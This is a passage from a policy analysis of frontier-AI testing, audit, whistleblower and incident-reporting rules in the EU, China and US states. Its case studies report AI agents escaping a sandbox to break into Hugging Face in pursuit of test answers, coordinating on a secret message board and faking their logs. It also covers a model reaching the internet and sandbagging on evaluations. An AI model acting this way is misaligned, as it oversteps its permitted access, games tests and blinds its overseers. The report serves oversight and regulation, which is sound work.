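The code is stricter about how hard testers must try. They must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and use tools that match those customers will connect to it. Where appropriate, they should get a version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can prevent testers from seeing what the model could do if somebody removed them. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. The report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials don't have to rely entirely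 on the developer's scores.

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators. The think tank interface, which supported outside assessment before release, called this arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the code, with industry representatives opposed. The final text has two exceptions. First, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one released before the code was published in July 2025, when no assessment under the code was required. Second, a developer can skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

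Even when outside evaluators take part, they may not learn much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often give them limited access, little information and too little time, which can make the results less reliable. It adds that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

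The developer then uses the results in judging whether the risks are acceptable, and under the code it may proceed only if it finds that they are. The model must therefore pass, but the developer sets the criteria and assesses the result. The code allows the result to be a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number, and the AI Office has no official threshold to compare it with.

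### China's assessment before public launch

China does have official pass marks. Article 17 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" (translation published by the legal database CYRILLA) to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. An earlier draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version is narrower, but a company offering a general chatbot to a large audience would struggle to argue that the chatbot can't influence opinion. Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*), so a developer that uses a powerful model only inside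 the company doesn't need to file it.

Regulators run two procedures, filing and registration. A company files a model that it has developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently, but needs only to register an app that calls a model somebody else has filed, as AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* explains. By the end of February 2026, companies had filed 796 services and registered 481 apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. AppInChina reports that the regulator's totals had reached 988 filings and 598 registrations by the end of June, so regulators were accepting nearly 50 filings a month. Products must display their filing or registration number. Officials may take down an unfiled service, especially if it has many users or generates illegal content, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026)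 notes.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out what the assessment covers in a technical document issued in February 2024, six months after the measures took effect. Companies were to assess their services against its requirements and submit the report when filing, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by the American research centre CSET. A national standard based on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not an offence in itself, but it is meant to support filing, and a company that departs from it risks having its filing refused. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET doubts that officials can enforce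 the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

Companies build three banks of questions, which they should update at least once a month, and test the model on random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
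| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't reach it by adding a filter that blocks bad answers. Human reviewers and automated tools each check a sample, and the model has to reach 90% on both. The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must also be clean.

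### How a model passes or fails

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot in China. It tests the chatbot on 1,000 questions from the first bank. Reviewers find a listed risk in 70 of the answers and automated tools find a listed risk in 80, so the scores are 93% and 92%, both above the pass mark. The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%, which is enough to pass.

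But the chatbot also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 8%, perhaps because it has learned to avoid anything that mentions ethnic minorities or Chinese history. The limit is 5%, or 15 questions, and the standard requires every result to be satisfactory, so the chatbot fails. The company retrains it to answer more freely and tests it again. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, and if its other scores are still satisfactory, it passes this part of the assessment.

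A high average score can hide repeated failures on a single risk. The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the rest as it likes. If only 50 of the 2,000 concern ethnic hatred, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that gave a hateful answer to all 25 and made no other mistakes would score 97.5%.

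The company also writes its own test questions, so it could meet the pass marks by writing easy ones. Officials and outside evaluators can use the standard to run their own tests, which should discourage this.

### Which values the Chinese questions test

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first, headed "socialist core values", has eight items, including subversion of state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second covers discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation, health and other traits. The other three cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy and reputation, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

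China has set a numerical requirement for fairness testing, which the EU and the American states have not. The question bank must cover nine discrimination risks with at least 50 questions on each, for a total of at least 450. These questions test whether the chatbot produces discriminatory content, not whether it treats people differently. A model could pass them all and still rank older job applicants below younger ones with the same qualifications.

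The bank of questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. To meet the standard, a developer therefore has to make its model discuss politics acceptably rather than refuse to discuss it.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, though some could cover a dangerous answer indirectly. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, might count as endangering somebody's health or as content that another law prohibits. But the company has no duty to include questions that test for such answers, and a model could fail all of them and still score 90%. In a Carnegie report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A model with that ability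 could pass the Chinese assessment without anybody testing for it.

The 2024 document did advise providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. This was general advice, with no test questions or pass mark, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent clause. Chinese regulators may deal with these dangers elsewhere, but the test a chatbot must pass before launch does not cover them.

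### South Korea and the American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large models to assess the models' risks and report to the science ministry, but it leaves the assessment methods to a ministry notice. Unlike the EU's code, the Act doesn't list dangerous capabilities that developers must test for. It also doesn't set a test result that would prevent release.

The laws of California, New York and Illinois come closest to requiring only reporting. A large developer can comply even if no outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, as long as its published summary says so. The laws require a particular test only if the developer has committed to it in its own framework. President Biden's 2023 executive order, now withdrawn, briefly created a federal reporting duty by directing developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the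 government.

### Voluntary testing by government institutes

The American and British governments test frontier models by agreement with the developers. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings.

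Neither institute has a statutory power to demand access, fine the company or delay the launch, so a developer that declines testing can still release its model. One that agrees can negotiate over which version the testers see and for how long. Developers do have reasons to take part. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a company can't easily get, and refusing could damage relations with the government, which is an important customer. These reasons are probably weakest when a company is rushing to release a model ahead of a rival or expects embarrassing results.

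Voluntary access to models can be slow. EU officials sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. That was only weeks before the Commission gained the power to evaluate models without a developer's consent. The timing suggests that the coming deadline helped, though other pressures may have mattered more. Since 2 August, blocking such an evaluation has been "finable on its own", a lawyer at Sidley Austin told the outlet.

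The American position may also be changing in practice. According to The Next Web, developers face demands from Washington as well as Brussels for review of their models before release. But Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require approval.

### Results depend on the tester

Many technical experts doubt that legally required tests can reveal much about severe risks, because the results depend on how hard the tester tries. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the EU code's rule on testing effort with the practice of eight developers. Its examples include flexible limits on how much text a model can generate in cyber tests and five attempts at a task in weapons tests.

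The number of attempts a tester allows can alone determine whether a model is cleared. Suppose a model completes a difficult step in making a pathogen on 20% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of about 20%. A tester who allows five, and counts the task as completed if any attempt works, will record about 67%, because the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.8^5, or roughly 33%. If the developer has set its threshold at 50%, only the first tester will clear the model. Better prompts, extra tools or further training could raise the score again. The model might also deliberately underperform when it detects a test, a problem known as sandbagging, which testers are supposed to minimise under the EU's code.

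A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it can't. Experts also don't agree on what score would be too high. China's 90% pass mark is workable because most of the failures it covers are fairly minor, such as an insulting answer or a false claim. The same mark would make no sense for biological weapons, because a model could pass even if one answer in ten gave working instructions for building one.

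Supporters of testing duties can reply that the duties can take effect before the standards exist. China's measures took effect in August 2023 without any pass marks, which a technical document supplied within about six months. A national standard followed in November 2025. The EU AI Act provides for a similar sequence, since developers can rely on the code until a European standard replaces it. The code also becomes more demanding as testing improves, because signatories must use state-of-the-art methods and update their reports if a better method casts serious doubt on an earlier assessment.

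The Chinese precedent supports only part of this reply. Chinese regulators already had official lists of illegal and harmful online content, so the committee could turn an existing censorship policy into test questions. No government has a comparable list for loss of control, and when the Chinese committee revised its document, it dropped the clause on such risks instead of writing a test for it. The EU's approach has a different weakness, which is that the code defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best practice.

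Regulators could still standardise testing effort long before anyone agrees on what score counts as safe. They could specify how many attempts a tester must allow, which version of the model to use, and how much time and computing power to spend. Different developers' results would then at least be comparable, and officials could tell whether a low score reflected a safe model or too little testing. The code's 20 business days are a start, but the code offers that figure only as an example of what is appropriate, so a developer in a hurry can argue that its own tests needed less time.

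## Audits, inspections and whistleblower reports

A developer that tests its own model also decides how to describe the results. To check that description, outsiders need access to the company's documents, its data or the model itself. A regulator may have the legal power to demand this access, or a law may require the company to hire an independent auditor. Otherwise, outsiders depend on the company to give them access voluntarily or on an employee to disclose what the company hasn't.

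### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission three powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it has been able to use through the AI Office since August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence that runs from asking questions to taking a model off the market. Each has its own conditions:

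1. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation it must keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether it complies. Officials don't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do so if the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts and demand technical access to the model, including its source code.
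3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk.

Oddly, Article 93 doesn't attach this last condition to withdrawing a model, which is a harsher step. A court would probably still expect strong evidence.

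Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and a security researcher then publishes signs that it can. The AI Office asks for the test records, which show that the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task. Since the records aren't enough to settle the matter, the office appoints experts, gets access to the model and finds that it often succeeds on later attempts. The Commission can then order better safeguards.

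The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding access or ordering a measure. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their conduct to end an investigation. Such agreements could produce results faster than a long dispute, but the promises could also be vague. According to The Next Web, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic in August about cyber incidents involving their models.

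A developer that refuses a request for information or access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, even if its model turns out to be safe. But none of the three articles lets officials enter a company's offices and search its records, as EU competition officials can. The act also mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so officials might struggle to get access to a research model that never leaves the company.

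### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's law requires an independent audit, but California and New York have no equivalent requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required audits in California, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Levi and colleagues. The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and the developer must provide all the material the audit needs, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. A summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within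 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results.

The auditor mainly compares what a company did with what it promised in its framework. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees the audit as part of a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works as intended, but that is true only in a limited sense. If a company promises that two senior managers will approve every release and that outside testers will have three weeks with each model, the auditor can check the signatures and dates. If it promises only to "consider" outside testing, the auditor has little to check, and a clean audit would reveal almost nothing about how dangerous the model is.

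The audit could still uncover a broken promise that California officials would probably miss, because SB 53 gives them no right to examine a model. Attorney General Rob Bonta can demand documents in an investigation, and he has announced one into OpenAI. But he announced it after the company disclosed an incident, and a skipped safety check may not be visible outside the company.

### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

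In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

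OpenAI chose the dates that the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which is 18 days. Nearly everything they read was from 7 July or later. They agreed with the company on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded everything else, including:

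- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well the company investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes were adequate
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour arose in training

The dates also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun by May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

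The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth. But they had to request data and couldn't search the company's systems themselves, and they had no access to the model responsible for most of the attack. To get through the transcripts in time, they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, copies of which had also taken part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

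The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a secret message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Outsiders could hardly have established this without the transcripts. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but according to METR, it removed nothing important beyond the removals marked in the report.

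The choice of questions limited the report more than the redactions did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, praised the report but told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it hardly dealt with OpenAI's failures as an organisation, including what the company knew and when. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, covering events before and after the attack. The outside researchers didn't see that report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task. Their inquiry therefore doesn't give the public an independent assessment of whether the company responded properly.

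METR, which worked by invitation, also acknowledges that its researchers knew their report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Officials using Article 92 would have less reason to worry about this, because a developer can't lawfully refuse them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

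At Anthropic, METR had wider access but much less freedom to publish what it saw. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

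METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence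 it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have settled on 1.3 or 3 from the same data, but other experts can't analyze what was redacted.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic even as an invited reviewer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey about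 the use of Anthropic's model.

In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving ongoing "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

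Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.

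METR's public criticism of Anthropic reduces the worry about personal ties but doesn't remove it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't end its supervision after an unwelcome finding, because the supervisor's powers come from a statute. Anthropic's commitment specifies who must act and what they must do, but no authority can enforce it and breaking it carries no set penalty, so it is not an operational obligation.

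### Protection for staff who report

Employees may notice problems that outside evaluators would not think to ask about. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who makes a protected report, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

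California's statute also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. Illinois's law has a similar channel and adds access to a state hotline on workplace rights. Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's, but the monthly updates and quarterly reports are already in California's statute.

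| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anonymous channel at large developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can an employee sue under the AI law? | Yes, over retaliation | No | No |

The right to sue is an important advantage of California's law. An employee who wins can recover legal fees and obtain a court order against the company, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, so an employee there who loses her job would have to rely on that office or on the state's general employment laws.

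The main criticism of California's law is that it covers too few people. It protects only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes safety researchers, but it may not include an engineer who maintains the company's servers and finds AI agents leaving messages for one another, because managing such risks isn't her job. Contractors also appear to be excluded. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

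California's general employment law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, including SB 53. But an engineer who reports a danger that involves no breach of the law has much less protection. This matters because developers write their own frameworks. If a framework doesn't mention agents communicating in secret, the company may not have broken any promise by allowing it.

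New York's AI law doesn't mention whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law protects current and former employees and individual contractors. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than one doing the same work in California.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff. It is less clear how much it would help an employee in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

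### Independence, secrecy and the supply of auditors

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that hopes to be hired again the following year has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the company. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment, but it still needs companies to keep inviting it.

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley cites as a parallel, requires the largest online platforms to have independent audits. It bars auditors that have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit, and limits how many years in a row one firm can audit the same platform. In the United States, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers, DLA Piper notes. An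 auditor that could lose its licence would have a reason to be strict. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts the draft's compulsory outside assessment with the EU's product rules, which rely on manufacturers to declare their own compliance, though the EU treats general-purpose models separately. Illinois could accept federal audits in place of its own if the federal requirements were at least as strict, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

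Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to enforcement when the person who sees them can act on what they find. EU officials must keep a developer's secrets and source code confidential, but they can base an order on them. In Illinois, the public will see only a redacted audit report, and the state's public report on the act must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. But the auditor will have seen the evidence and can report a breach to officials who can penalise it. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, but could only publish a conclusion and describe what was missing.

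Few people can do this work. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks over an 11-week period and dealt mainly with one subject. Repeating it at six developers every year would take only three or four full-time experts, but a full safety audit would cover far more subjects. The developers also compete for the same experts and can usually pay them more.

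Some experts doubt that auditors would know what to measure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is ahead of the science. Cotra points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with established accounting rules, but an AI auditor has no equivalent for this risk. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop such standards if they have to rely on judgements whose evidence they can't see, so redactions like Anthropic's hinder that work even when the company has good reasons for them.

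Her objection applies mostly to audits that assess whether a model is safe. The Illinois audit doesn't have to assess that, so it can start before the science matures.

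## Duties to report incidents

When a model does something dangerous between audits or inspections, the developer is often the first to know, and officials may hear about it only if the developer tells them. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have therefore passed laws requiring developers to report such incidents. These duties already apply in California and the EU, and will start on 1 January 2027 in New York and Illinois.

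### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states use the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
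4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only deception can trigger the duty to report before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would require the developer to report the theft only if somebody was hurt as a result. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion in damage that would make a harm catastrophic.

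California's legislators added the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control late in the bill's passage, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. New York first passed a much wider definition of an incident. According to Mondaq, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". National Law Review also lists critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. New York dropped this definition when it rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law.

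### Deadlines, recipients and contents

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days |
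| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | Date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures |
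| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2029 | The act's confidentiality rules apply |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from the states' public records laws. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

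When a deadline starts matters as well as how long it is. Suppose a developer's monitoring system raises an alert on a Monday. By Wednesday the engineers have good reason to believe that a model has deceived them in a way that meets the definition, but they don't confirm it for another 19 days. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the report by that first Saturday. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it confirmed it, which would make the report due more than five weeks after the alert.

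Officials in California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their legislature, their governor and the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office has more freedom and can share both incident reports and the summaries that large developers send about risks from internal use. Those summaries don't appear in the other two states' sharing clauses.

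### The EU's serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but its threshold is much lower. An incident qualifies if it leads to a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

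The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers the theft of model weights, which the American states don't require developers to report unless somebody is injured. Reports under the code should also contain far more information than the states ask for, including the chain of events, an analysis of the cause, and what the developer has done or plans to do about it.

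### The Hugging Face breach under California law

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, agents built on two of the models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were looking for the test's answers, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, when SB 53 had been in force for more than six months.

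Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply, and an incident must meet all three of its elements.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents did get round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define for an AI agent, especially if it depends on what the agent intended. The agents may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception became stronger in late August, when the outside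 inquiry OpenAI had permitted found that agents had left one another secret messages and, as Mission Local reported, faked parts of their own activity logs.

The behaviour must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took the law to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would escape and attack a real company. This line can be hard to draw. In an earlier case, in April, a researcher testing an early Mythos model at Anthropic asked it to escape from a closed system and send a message back, according to KQED. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The exclusion would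 clearly cover the escape the researcher asked for, if that involved deception at all, but it might not cover reaching the wider internet.

The hardest element to establish is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that greater hacking ability does make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. A breach with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. The state could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and that this incident involved both. It would still have to establish that the incident showed an attack on a catastrophic scale had become materially more likely. The statute doesn't specify how to measure that increase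 or what level of risk to compare it with.

Requiring all three elements makes the duty much narrower than any one of them suggests. Suppose a company's lawyer estimates a 70% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that the behaviour fell outside the purpose of the test, and a 30% chance that it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If these questions are independent, the chance that the company had to report is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 17%.

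State officials also concluded that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. His statement is evidence of how the office reads the law, but it is not a court ruling, and he made it before the outside inquiry published its evidence about the logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

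Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

Even if the law had applied, it would have required very little information. OpenAI could have complied with a date, a reason and a few sentences, which is less than it published voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would probably leave unanswered:

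- How hard was it for the models to escape, and had OpenAI secured the test environment properly?
- Did the instructions or incentives in the test push the models towards this behaviour?
- How long did OpenAI take to detect the breach, stop it and warn Hugging Face?
- Had similar incidents occurred earlier?
- When would OpenAI resume testing, and with what new safeguards?

The reporting section of SB 53 does not let the emergency office demand these answers. If a developer's model attacks a company, the section also doesn't require the developer to tell that company. KQED contrasts the confidential reports under SB 53 with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose the breach.

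### Whether EU law covered an unreleased model

Under EU law, the type of incident was less of an obstacle to a reporting duty, since the Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The main obstacle was that OpenAI had not released the model chiefly responsible. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is put on the market, and cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that this model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Article 55's duties also apply only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

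The first of two ways round this difficulty is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents were acting on real systems once they reached Hugging Face, but the act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial meant to gather data outside a laboratory, which describes a planned exercise better than an accidental escape. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the exclusion applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained test, and that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the act needs updating.

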